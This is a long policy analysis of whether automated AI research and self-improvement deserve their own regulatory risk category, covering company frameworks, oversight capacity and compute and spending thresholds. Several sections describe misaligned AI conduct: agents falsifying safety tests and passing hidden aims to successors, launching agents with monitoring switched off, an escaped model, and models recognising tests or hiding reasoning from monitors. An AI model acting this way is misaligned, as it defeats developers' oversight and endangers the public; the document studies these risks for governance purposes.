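OpenAI used to cover self-improvement under "Model Autonomy", together with a model's ability to act alone for long periods and to copy itself. In 2025 it made self-improvement a tracked category of its own and moved the other two abilities to "research categories", which it studies but doesn't yet consider ready for tracking.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the split. First, a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" is a separate danger, and the harm it leads to may be irreversible. Second, the tests for self-improvement differ from those for the other abilities.

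Self-improvement doesn't perfectly fit OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability, which require a plausible route to severe harm. The company defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Faster research doesn't cause either by itself, but OpenAI is concerned that new capabilities and risks could appear too quickly for its oversight to catch them. Self-improvement also fits rather well among the company's research categories, which include capabilities that do "not cause direct risks" but could undermine the safeguards against other risks.

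Google is instead concerned that someone could misuse a model that speeds up AI research, either to build powerful models unsafely or to spread them. Amazon is concerned that automated research could speed up the development of models that pose greater biological, cyber or other severe risks. That makes automated research a risk factor in the terms used earlier, but Amazon still lists it beside the hazards, with its own threshold. A company can therefore see automated research as a risk factor and still make it a distinct category.

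The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, describes a looser consensus. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), its members largely agree on three domains:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- Advanced cyber threats.
- "Advanced autonomous behavior threats", which include AI systems that pursue goals their developers never intended and systems that improve themselves rapidly, for example by fully automating AI research.

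Every member's framework covers at least two of the three, so a member could leave out the last one. The Forum also admits that autonomous behaviour has no historical precedent and no established method of assessment. It prefers to include risks that are severe, credible, hard to reverse and greater than those from existing tools. It includes rapid self-improvement because such improvement could outpace governance and leave less time to deal with other risks. The members therefore agree that the danger belongs somewhere in a framework, but they don't agree that it needs its own category.

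### One company, two classifications

OpenAI classifies self-improvement in two ways. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It uses the EU code's four risk categories and puts self-improvement under loss of control, as one way people might lose control. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

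OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's law. Its promise to halt development at Critical self-improvement is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, so California probably couldn't enforce that promise.

The legal document also covers less of the work inside the company. It applies to models OpenAI has released, but to internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might get around oversight. Its tiers for loss of control combine research ability with deception. The middle tier describes a model that can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection. A model that excelled at research but couldn't hide anything from its monitors would match only half of this description.

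OpenAI's practice gives some support to both sides of the dispute. The company made self-improvement a distinct category in its own rules, but used the law's existing categories in the document it wrote to satisfy the law.

### What the tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model in September, describes five tests of self-improvement. The one closest to everyday research uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. That was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

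The other four tests are about building and training models:

- The model writes fast, correct low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
- It speeds up the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. Astra did better than its predecessor, but OpenAI cautions that this does not show an ability to design and operate a full-scale training run.
- It has five hours to improve an existing open-source model, and must choose the training data and the method itself.
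- It solves 72 machine-learning problems of the kind that appear in public competitions.

None of the five directly measures how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers overall, which is what the High threshold describes. Researchers who spend most of their week waiting for experiments to finish would save little time even if a model could fix most bugs. A model that fails on the hardest bugs could still save a great deal of time on routine work. OpenAI therefore has to use judgement to turn the scores into a rating.

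OpenAI's November assessment nevertheless put Astra over the High threshold, a week after Anthropic's disclosure about its own, different threshold. The High rating did not require a halt, which is required only at the Critical level.

### Who decides whether a model has crossed the line

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject its advice without approval from anyone outside the company, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

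OpenAI uses outside testers for some risks, but apparently not for self-improvement. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in the report on GPT-5.5. The GPT-6 Astra card also names no outside tester for self-improvement, although outside organisations tested the model's biological abilities (SecureBio) and cyber abilities (Irregular). The LessWrong post calls for independent bodies to decide when a model has crossed a threshold, because a developer has a strong commercial interest in continuing. It also criticises OpenAI for not defining the safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

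These tests use a company's private experiments and hardware, so an outsider would need a lot of access. But a company can arrange this if it wants to, as Anthropic did when it gave METR access to its internal data and staff for 11 weeks.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see some of the same internal material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code and unfinished models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, this falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The first assessments cover whether models are aligned with their developers' intentions and whether safeguards work. They should produce useful evidence about the safety of research agents, but they don't directly check whether a model has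 reached the High or Critical level in self-improvement.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much can depend on a company's own judgement. After the break-in, some outside experts thought the model must have reached Critical in cybersecurity, while OpenAI was still rating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026). "Superhuman research-scientist agent" leaves more room for argument than the cyber threshold, which refers to a fairly concrete ability, breaking into well-protected systems.

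Companies can also misjudge a model's abilities in good faith. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in Constantin's report. When safeguards begin only at a threshold, a company that rates a model too low will apply too few safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These measures protect against a misbehaving research agent, whatever its self-improvement rating.

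### Rewriting the policy

A company can also change the thresholds themselves. OpenAI once promised not to release any model it rated above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework could allow OpenAI to release even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets limits on such adjustments, including a requirement that they not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but OpenAI would decide whether an adjustment did so.

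The Frontier Model Forum says that a company that sticks to a fixed standard may fall behind less careful rivals. But if every company instead considers only how much risk its own model adds to that from models already available, the accepted level of risk can rise gradually, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Automated research could make this dilemma worse, because a company that stopped at its threshold would also lose the help of its best research model.

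In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again because the framework no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI could keep, tighten or drop the self-improvement category in the new version without needing a regulator's approval.

OpenAI's latest proposal for the whole industry does not use automated AI research as a category. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI considers its closest approximation to a model's IQ. To go past the first threshold, a developer would have to show above all that people could still monitor the model reliably. This threshold would apply to a highly capable model whether or not its developer used it for AI research.

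## The case for a category of its own

Researchers who build and test each new AI model themselves have many chances to notice that something is wrong. Supporters of a separate category fear that automation will remove those chances before any regulator sees a finished product.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, asks researchers to treat automated AI research as "a distinct safety problem". The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, considers the potential threat serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Lermen reports that 20 of 25 AI researchers interviewed by another team named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report from the same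 interviews that 14 ranked it as a serious or primary risk.

Few of these writers spell out a legal category, but together their arguments amount to a case for one. It has three premises:

1. People keep AI safe by understanding how their company trains and tests its models, and by stepping in when something looks wrong. Automated research gradually removes them from that process.
2. The danger arises inside the company, before there is a product for anyone outside to assess.
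3. It bears on biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and every other risk domain at once, so no single domain's rule is responsible for it.

If all three hold, automated research needs an entry of its own, with duties that begin inside the company.

The third premise matters most for the choice of category, because someone could accept the first two and still put the duties under loss of control. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, takes a position close to this. The report uses "handoff" to mean that a company gives AI agents first the research work, then the checking of that work, and finally the decisions. It calls for rules aimed at handoff, but describes handoff as a driver of loss of control.

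### More output than people can read

Lermen estimates that a company's research agents could write roughly a trillion words a day. He imagines 10,000 agents working at once, each writing about 1,000 tokens a second. Tokens are short pieces of text, and he counts each as one word.

If 1,000 researchers spent 40 hours a week reading at 250 words a minute, they would get through about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of the output. Lermen assumes that the number of agents grows in line with the world's AI computing capacity, which has doubled every seven months since 2022. On that assumption, the same 1,000 people could read only about a millionth of the output by September 2030.

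Some of these assumptions are generous. The writing speed comes from a demonstration on Nvidia's recent chips. Lermen also assumes that the chips never stand idle, because other agents use them while one waits for a result, and that enough computing power is left for the experiments. But the number of agents is realistic. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. They also cite its finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. If that applies to these agents, about 6,000 would be active at once. Even if Lermen's total were a hundred times too high, the agents would still write a hundred times as much as the 1,000 researchers could read.

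A more serious objection is that nobody needs to read everything an agent writes. The head of a laboratory doesn't read every page of every notebook, and much of an agent's writing is rough work. But people do need to read the parts that contain the faults.

At Anthropic, AI monitors choose most of the agents' work that people review. The monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and people read about 50 of them. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that human safety reviewers see at most about one transcript in a million. This excludes engineers who check work they requested, so the share that people see is higher. If an incident suddenly produced 5,000 flags, reviewers working at the usual rate would need about two years to clear them. The company could speed up in an emergency, though nobody knows by how much.

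### Losing the ability to spot a fault

Oversight also depends on what the reviewers know. Researchers who build a system learn how it can fail, and they get less of that practice when agents do the building. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), an earlier paper by Chan and others, warns that people could lose the detailed understanding they need to find errors in systems and code. The agents' results might also be harder to follow if, for instance, they relied on unfamiliar mathematics. And a company with capable agents might employ fewer researchers, which would leave fewer people to check the agents' work.

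Some experimental evidence supports this. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had help from AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. The developers were learning something new, so the result may not apply to experts who know their system well. But if agents keep rewriting the system, even the experts have to keep learning it.

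Some staff at AI companies say they already feel this. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they had no idea why. These are anecdotes, but they come from people whose job is to understand the code.

People may also stop checking work they are able to check. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation, which found that people tend to stop double-checking a machine once it has been right a few times. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial at Anthropic in which researchers secretly assigned an AI agent an option to favour, and the people working with the agent chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the agent's influence is unclear.

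Bodkin and colleagues propose a remedy they call a comprehension audit. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. A rule on biological weapons is very unlikely to require such an audit, although a broad rule on loss of control might.

### A flawed model helps to build the next one

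Suppose a research agent has acquired an aim that its developers did not intend, and they set it to work on the next model. Agents already write and filter training data, supply some of the signals that reward a model during training, and help analyse its safety tests. The agent could add training examples that teach its successor the same aim, and falsify the results of the test that would have revealed that aim. The developers would think the successor was safe and give it the next round of research.

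Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". Each new model would be more capable than the last and probably better at hiding the flaw. When a model misbehaves today, its developer can go back to an earlier version, retrain it or pause. Lermen worries that a misaligned system far more capable than people might be able to prevent all three.

This is still a hypothesis. Pistillo and colleagues describe no case in which a model passed its aims to a successor, but they report events that would make such a case harder to detect. OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring switched off. Standard alignment tests have also failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is further evidence of weak oversight inside a developer.

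The cycle could begin at today's pace of progress, in a company that had automated only part of its research, so it doesn't need an intelligence explosion.

### Three ways to cause harm

Chan and colleagues give the fullest support for the third premise, that automated research affects every risk domain. They describe three ways an intelligence explosion could make advanced AI more dangerous.

First, AI could improve faster than society can adapt. An AI system might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. The gap may be smaller for cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders both work mostly with software and could both work as fast as AI allows. A model with dangerous biological abilities might also arrive before the safeguards against its misuse.

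Second, people could lose oversight and control, through the loss of expertise and the tampering with successors described above.

Third, checks on power could fail. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and other countries can restrain a powerful actor only while that actor can't vastly outthink them all. An intelligence explosion could remove these checks by widening the gap between a company's internal models and the models everyone else has. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models were four months behind the best closed ones. If progress inside one company became ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace.

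A company or government with secret access to such models might use them to persuade key officials, or to turn a small military lead into a decisive one. Rivals who expected this might threaten to act first. A government that had automated its main functions would also need fewer people's cooperation to seize more power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* adds that a handful of people inside the company could end up making the decisions about dangerous models because few other researchers were left.

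Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may surpass people in mathematics and cybersecurity long before they do so in general, which would give society more time. They also acknowledge that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the effects even of systems that surpassed people at everything, and that competitors might catch up quickly enough to preserve the balance of power.

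The first and third harms depend largely on how much progress accelerates, but the second, loss of oversight, doesn't. If AI keeps improving at a steady pace, the case for a separate category rests mostly on this second harm, which is also the one that fits most easily under an existing domain, loss of control.

### Two thresholds and four safeguards

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025) was an early attempt to turn these worries into duties. It came out of a two-day workshop of 20 experts from several countries, and its authors work at Western and Chinese institutions, including Redwood Research and the Shanghai AI Lab.

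They distinguish two types of risk. One comes from automating the research process, whatever the speed, and the other from rapid improvement in what AI systems can do. Each has a threshold, and a developer should have two safeguards in place before reaching it.

| Threshold | Risks | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents automate most internal research and engineering | Agents sabotage safety work, or use the company's computers for dangerous projects of their own | Staff thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of training and testing. Tools detect serious misuse of computing power by agents. |
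| AI agents can dramatically speed up the improvement of catastrophic capabilities | Safeguards and governments fall behind, and dangerous systems spread through theft or by copying themselves | The developer quickly tells its home government about new catastrophic risks. Security stops both people and AI systems from stealing critical software. |

A company reaches the first threshold when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Anthropic may already have reached it. If AI accounts for most of the near-doubling in pace that METR estimated, giving up the agents would cut the company's speed by almost half, and the layoffs would probably not slow it any more than that.

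The second threshold is further off, and Clymer and colleagues say that AI may never reach it. Agents would have to be able to improve themselves or other systems quickly, for example within a year, until those systems could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this with no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give, and with "little compute", which the paper defines as less than 100 times what leading developers use for training. At first, only a few companies or governments could supply that much.

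A company might meet one threshold without the other if it automated most of its research but progress hardly sped up. It would need the first two safeguards, because its agents could still sabotage safety work, but it might not need the other two. A law that applied only once there were signs of an intelligence explosion would not cover this company.

The paper also supports the second premise. When Clymer and colleagues wrote it, the American and British government institutes tested models only before external release and had no way to track models that companies used internally. Governments would learn about such models earlier under the third safeguard, although Clymer and colleagues add that governments may need new legal powers to act on what they learn.

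The paper shows that experts from rival countries could agree on duties specific to automated research, but it doesn't propose a law. It describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action" and offers no specific measurement for the second threshold. It also warns that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A company that started when the paper appeared would finish in the spring of 2027 at the earliest.

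### Could AI do the overseeing?

One reply to the first premise is that a model able to do research can also check it. AI monitors don't get tired, and they can read everything. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. AI could also speed up safety research, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge and Anthropic's experiment with research agents suggests.

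Lermen's main answer is that this reasoning is circular. A company can rely on an AI overseer only if the overseer is trustworthy, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Monitors may share the blind spots of the agents they watch, especially if both come from the same company. Many monitors also read a model's written reasoning, but models don't always write down their real reasoning. Some researchers are developing models that reason without readable text, and an agent told to make its successor more efficient might choose such a design.

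Lermen also expects automation to help capability research more than safety research. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so an agent can try thousands of changes and keep what works. Honesty is harder to score, partly because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. When Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model, the model wrote in about 1% of transcripts that it was being tested, but its internal activity showed signs that it recognised the test in 29%.

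Agents can also cheat on tests of capability, which weakens the contrast somewhat. But a company that overestimates its model's coding ability will usually find out when the code fails, while it may not find out that a model is dishonest until much later.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies test their oversight by planting flaws in their agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security does something similar, projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays to see how many they catch. Apollo Research has already run tests of this kind on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published equivalent for human reviewers. If monitors and reviewers together caught nearly everything, including flaws planted by a capable AI trying to hide them, the first premise would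 be much weaker.

### Do companies need to be told?

Another objection is that no company wants to lose control of its own research. President Trump made this argument in September 2026, telling reporters that technology executives would not let anything go wrong because "their companies are at stake", as Common Dreams reports. The argument has some merit, since sabotaged research is worthless to the company that paid for it, and OpenAI did pause some of its training after the summer's incidents.

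But competition pushes the other way, and more strongly as automation advances. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including five that people spend reviewing the work. Skipping the review saves only 5% of the time. If agents cut the other 95 hours to five, the review takes up half the project, and a company that skips it will work twice as fast as one that doesn't. Pistillo and colleagues expect this pressure to be strongest when companies believe that an early lead could become permanent, as Anthropic has suggested it could.

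A company also has less at stake in safety than the public does. Its owners can lose no more than the company is worth, while an escaped or sabotaged model could harm people who never bought its products. Even a company that wants to be careful can't respond to faults that its reviewers no longer see.

Many employees evidently don't think their companies' own interests are enough. In July, more than 1,300 staff at major AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, they asked governments to support an international effort to develop ways to manage increasingly automated AI development.

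## The case for handling it through other risk domains and general thresholds

People who share these fears can still oppose a separate category. Lermen himself counts faster progress in cyberattack and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the dangers of automated research, and regulators already have rules for those harms or are writing them. On this view, automated research is a risk factor, and regulators should tighten the existing rules as automation advances and place general duties on the few companies able to automate research on a large scale.

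### The harm comes from what the research produces

Safety engineers measure a risk by the harm it could do to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of that harm. The EU's code of practice uses the same two quantities.

Analysts can roughly estimate how many people would lose electricity in a cyberattack on a power grid, for how long, and how many might die. The Frontier Model Forum cites the British government's risk register, which calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. Nobody can place a doubling in the speed of AI research on that scale without knowing what the research will produce, which could be a better translator, a better vaccine designer or a better tool for breaking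 into banks.

The Forum's members decide which risks to include partly by tracing a path from a model to a severe outcome. In one path for automated research, research agents improve a model until it can design a pathogen. A terrorist then gets access to the model, makes the pathogen and releases it. The steps after the first are already part of the path for biological weapons, and safeguards that stop the terrorist will work whether people or AI systems improved the model.

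Evidence is also easier to gather for specific harms. A tester can check whether a model helps a novice grow a virus or can break into a copy of a company's network. A test of research ability measures how well a model does research, but not how many people might get hurt. This point is weaker than the one about severity because most laws list loss of control, which also has little track record, though loss of control at least describes a harmful event.

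### Counting the same harm twice

A separate entry could also lead regulators to count some of the harm twice. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI cyberattack is 2% a year while people do AI research, and 3% once AI systems do most of it. A regulator who uses the 3% figure has already included the effect of automation. If the regulator then adds an entry for automated research and puts the extra percentage point there too, the two entries will add up to 4% for a risk that is really 3%.

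The same is true of any number of domains. If the harm in each domain has a yearly probability *p* and a severity *s*, the total risk is the sum of *p* × *s* over all the domains. Automation raises some of the probabilities, so the sum already includes the risk it adds.

Each listed risk category brings its own duties, so a company might have to test the same model's cyber ability under two sets of rules, with two deadlines and perhaps two officials who disagree about the result. The EU's code tries to avoid this duplication by letting companies reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

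But two sets of duties can address the same harm without counting it twice, just as a lock and an alarm can both guard against the same burglar. If the separate category brought duties that no other domain has, such as the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, it would duplicate very little. The arithmetic also assumes that the listed domains contain all the harm, which supporters of a separate category dispute, and that whoever estimates each probability has allowed for automation. A regulator who keeps using the 2% figure leaves out the harm that automation adds.

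### Adjusting the rules for each domain

Regulators who rely on the existing domains therefore have to make sure that companies revise their estimates as automation advances. The EU's code already has most of the necessary steps, as its text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* shows. For cyberattack they would work like this:

1. The company decides in advance how much cyber risk is too much. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that it must define the levels by what a model can do. A template from METR suggests a level at which a model can "autonomously execute cyberattacks" of a given sophistication.
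2. It estimates when it will have a model above the highest level that any of its models has reached so far. Faster research brings this date forward.
3. It runs quick tests at set points during development. It can define these points by time, computing power, stage of development or who has access to the model.
4. If the tests suggest a problem, it assesses the model more thoroughly and adds safeguards. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it must repeat the process until the risk is acceptable.
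5. It decides whether to go on developing the model, use it or release it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) notes that this decision must depend on whether the risk is acceptable.

The code gives companies a lot of choice about when to run the quick tests, so a regulator who wanted earlier tests in response to automation would probably have to ask for them.

If a company tests its models every six months and its rate of progress doubles, it will make what used to be a year's worth of progress between tests. To monitor its models as closely as before, it would have to test every three months.

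The company also needs a wider safety margin, which means starting to prepare safeguards further below the dangerous level. The margin should be at least as large as the rise in the model's ability while the safeguards are being prepared. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on a cyber test and the safeguards take five months. The company should start at 70 if the score rises by 2 points a month, and at 60 if it rises by 4. METR's template adds a margin for uncertainty, which would lower both starting scores.

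Automation affects how secure a model needs to be, as well as when it should be tested. Clymer and colleagues warn that a stolen model might keep improving itself or other systems. A cyber or biological rule that accounted for this would base a model's security on both what it can do now and what a thief could turn it into.

American state laws offer a similar starting point. The policy analyst Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that both SB 53 and the RAISE Act refer to large-scale risks from a developer's internal use of its models. These laws would therefore be relevant to an escaped research agent even if no customer had ever used it.

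### Compute and capability thresholds

Regulators can also rely on general thresholds. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls a distinct legal category for the most advanced AI one of the few concrete proposals that industry and government mostly agree on, but they agree less about how to define it.

General thresholds are usually based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>. Large training runs need many chips, so regulators can see which companies are planning them. Caputo (2025) adds that the size of a run has roughly predicted how capable the model would be, which gives governments time to prepare. A compute threshold can therefore cover a company before anyone knows how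 much of its research is automated.

Better algorithms make this yardstick less reliable, and automated research could produce them faster. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that each leading company roughly quadruples its computing efficiency every year. Ball then imagines several ways automation might change that rate. The table applies Ball's figures to a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today.

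| Effect of automation | Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed a year later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Gain rises by a fifth | 4.8 times | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Gain doubles | 8 times | 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Gain rises tenfold | 40 times | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

Even without automation, a model as good as today's would drop below California's threshold within a year. In the last case, which Ball considers unlikely, it would also drop below the EU's.

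Companies could also dispute the count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if a rule leaves out discarded branches of a training run, developers could exploit the omission to hide much of their work from oversight.

A compute threshold can be too broad as well as too narrow. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years, and suggested that the European Commission consider thresholds based on capability.

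The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal agency develop such a definition and keep it up to date. A threshold based on overall capability would still cover a model that needed little computing power to train because of better algorithms. But a model has to be tested before anyone knows that it has crossed the threshold, whereas a company knows before training starts roughly how much computing power it will use.

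### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a threshold based on the developer instead of the model. For example, a law might cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research last year or plans to do so this year. They are open to other amounts, or to counting only spending on computing power.

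Supporters of regulating AI companies as a whole, rather than model by model, compare them with banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. A financial product that is safe today can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails, so regulators supervise the bank. AI developers are more like banks because they keep changing their models and depend on the same staff, security and software for all of them.

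Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about some dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a new training method, or fail to notice that an employee had sabotaged its safety systems. It might combine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has it. They also share the worry that a misaligned model could corrupt the models it helps build.

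Their proposal to regulate the company rather than the model also spares lawmakers from having to decide how the law should treat models that other models helped design. Suppose a model above the compute threshold discovers a better design, and the company uses that design to train a powerful successor below the threshold. If the law covered models, lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor should have the same legal status as the original model, and whether the answer changes if human researchers or smaller models helped with the discovery. They would face the same question about each later successor.

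Ball and Ramakrishnan say much less about what the company should have to do. They suggest that, at a minimum, it might regularly tell the government about major new capabilities in any model it is training, storing or using, and report big decisions between these updates. At the other extreme, they mention continuous inspections like those at nuclear power plants, but they don't choose between these options.

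Lawfare reports that American officials are considering another way to regulate companies, a self-regulatory organisation for AI like those in finance. Its rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, who could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts.

### One model under each rule

The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical case. In January, a company starts using a new model for its own research. It trained the model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and it spent $3 billion on AI research last year. The model scores 56 on the cyber test described above, where 80 is dangerous, and further training adds 2 points a month.

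At the start of March, the model's help doubles the pace of research, and its cyber score begins to rise by 4 points a month. The score is 60 in March, 76 in July and 80 in August. Cyber safeguards take five months to prepare.

If the company tests every six months, it will next test the model in July and find that the score is well above 70, the point at which it meant to start preparing safeguards. The safeguards will be ready in December, four months after the model becomes dangerous.

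If the company adjusts for automation, it will retest as soon as it notices the faster pace. In March it will find a score of 60, the score at which the wider margin requires it to start work on safeguards, and they will be ready in August. But if it doesn't notice until April, the safeguards will be a month late. Such a delay is quite likely, since faster progress can be seen only in hindsight.

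| Rule | Who acts first | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber rule, tests every six months | The company | It starts on safeguards in July and has them in December |
| Cyber rule, adjusted for automation | The company | It starts in March and has them in August |
| EU compute threshold | The company | General duties apply before January |
| California compute threshold | Nobody | The model stays below it |
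| Overall capability threshold | The company | When a broad test shows that the model has crossed it |
| Company spending above $1 billion | The company, by reporting to the government | Duties apply before January, and a quarterly report could reveal the faster pace by the end of March |

The spending threshold lets the government learn about the company early but doesn't by itself require any cyber safeguards, while the cyber rule requires safeguards but may do so too late, so the two kinds of rule work better together. The EU already combines them to some extent. Its compute threshold helps determine which companies have duties, and its four domains determine which harms those companies must always assess.

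The adjusted cyber rule works only if someone measures how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and a mild version of a distinct category would require the same measurement. The two sides therefore disagree less about collecting this information than about what should follow from it. Supporters of a distinct category want faster research to trigger separate duties, while opponents want it to change the dates and margins of existing duties.

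The example also shows how a successor could fall below the compute thresholds. If automation raises the yearly gain in efficiency from fourfold to eightfold, the company will need about eight months to match its January model with a quarter of the computing power. That is 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below both thresholds. The spending threshold would still cover the company.

The company would probably use the better algorithms to train a stronger model, not a cheaper one. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will likely exceed any compute threshold that lawmakers choose today. The gap matters more for small models, and for other companies that copy or steal the new method.

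### What defenders say about the gaps

Regulators could address the problem with compute thresholds by continually updating them. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can change the EU's threshold to reflect better algorithms, while California requires only a yearly reassessment. At Amodei's estimated rate, a threshold that was right at one yearly review would be four times too high by the next. If automation doubled the yearly gain, the threshold would be eight times too high.

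Rules triggered by a dangerous ability have a different weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such an ability is likely to appear during training, when it is hardest to measure. They also warn that a company will have less reason to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings the company under the law. A general threshold can remove this disincentive, because the company has to run the tests whatever the results. But it can't make the tests accurate, and a company could still test less thoroughly than it should.

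*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, by Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), gives another argument against general thresholds. They argue that computing power and model size are easy to measure but often poor guides to harm, so rules based on them tend to be broad but shallow. They would regulate the uses of AI and their effects instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that this comes too late for dangers such as deception, which may arise in training and which users have little ability to detect. Their reply is stronger for automated research, where the developer may be the only user.

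Enforcement is a problem for both kinds of rule. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no American law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. Ball doesn't want the government to write detailed standards yet, because he doubts officials could design good ones. But he agrees that someone should check whether companies follow their own plans, a check that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for. He suggests private auditors under federal oversight, and estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. A separate category for automated research would need auditors just as much.

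A company could stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that the split would be obvious.

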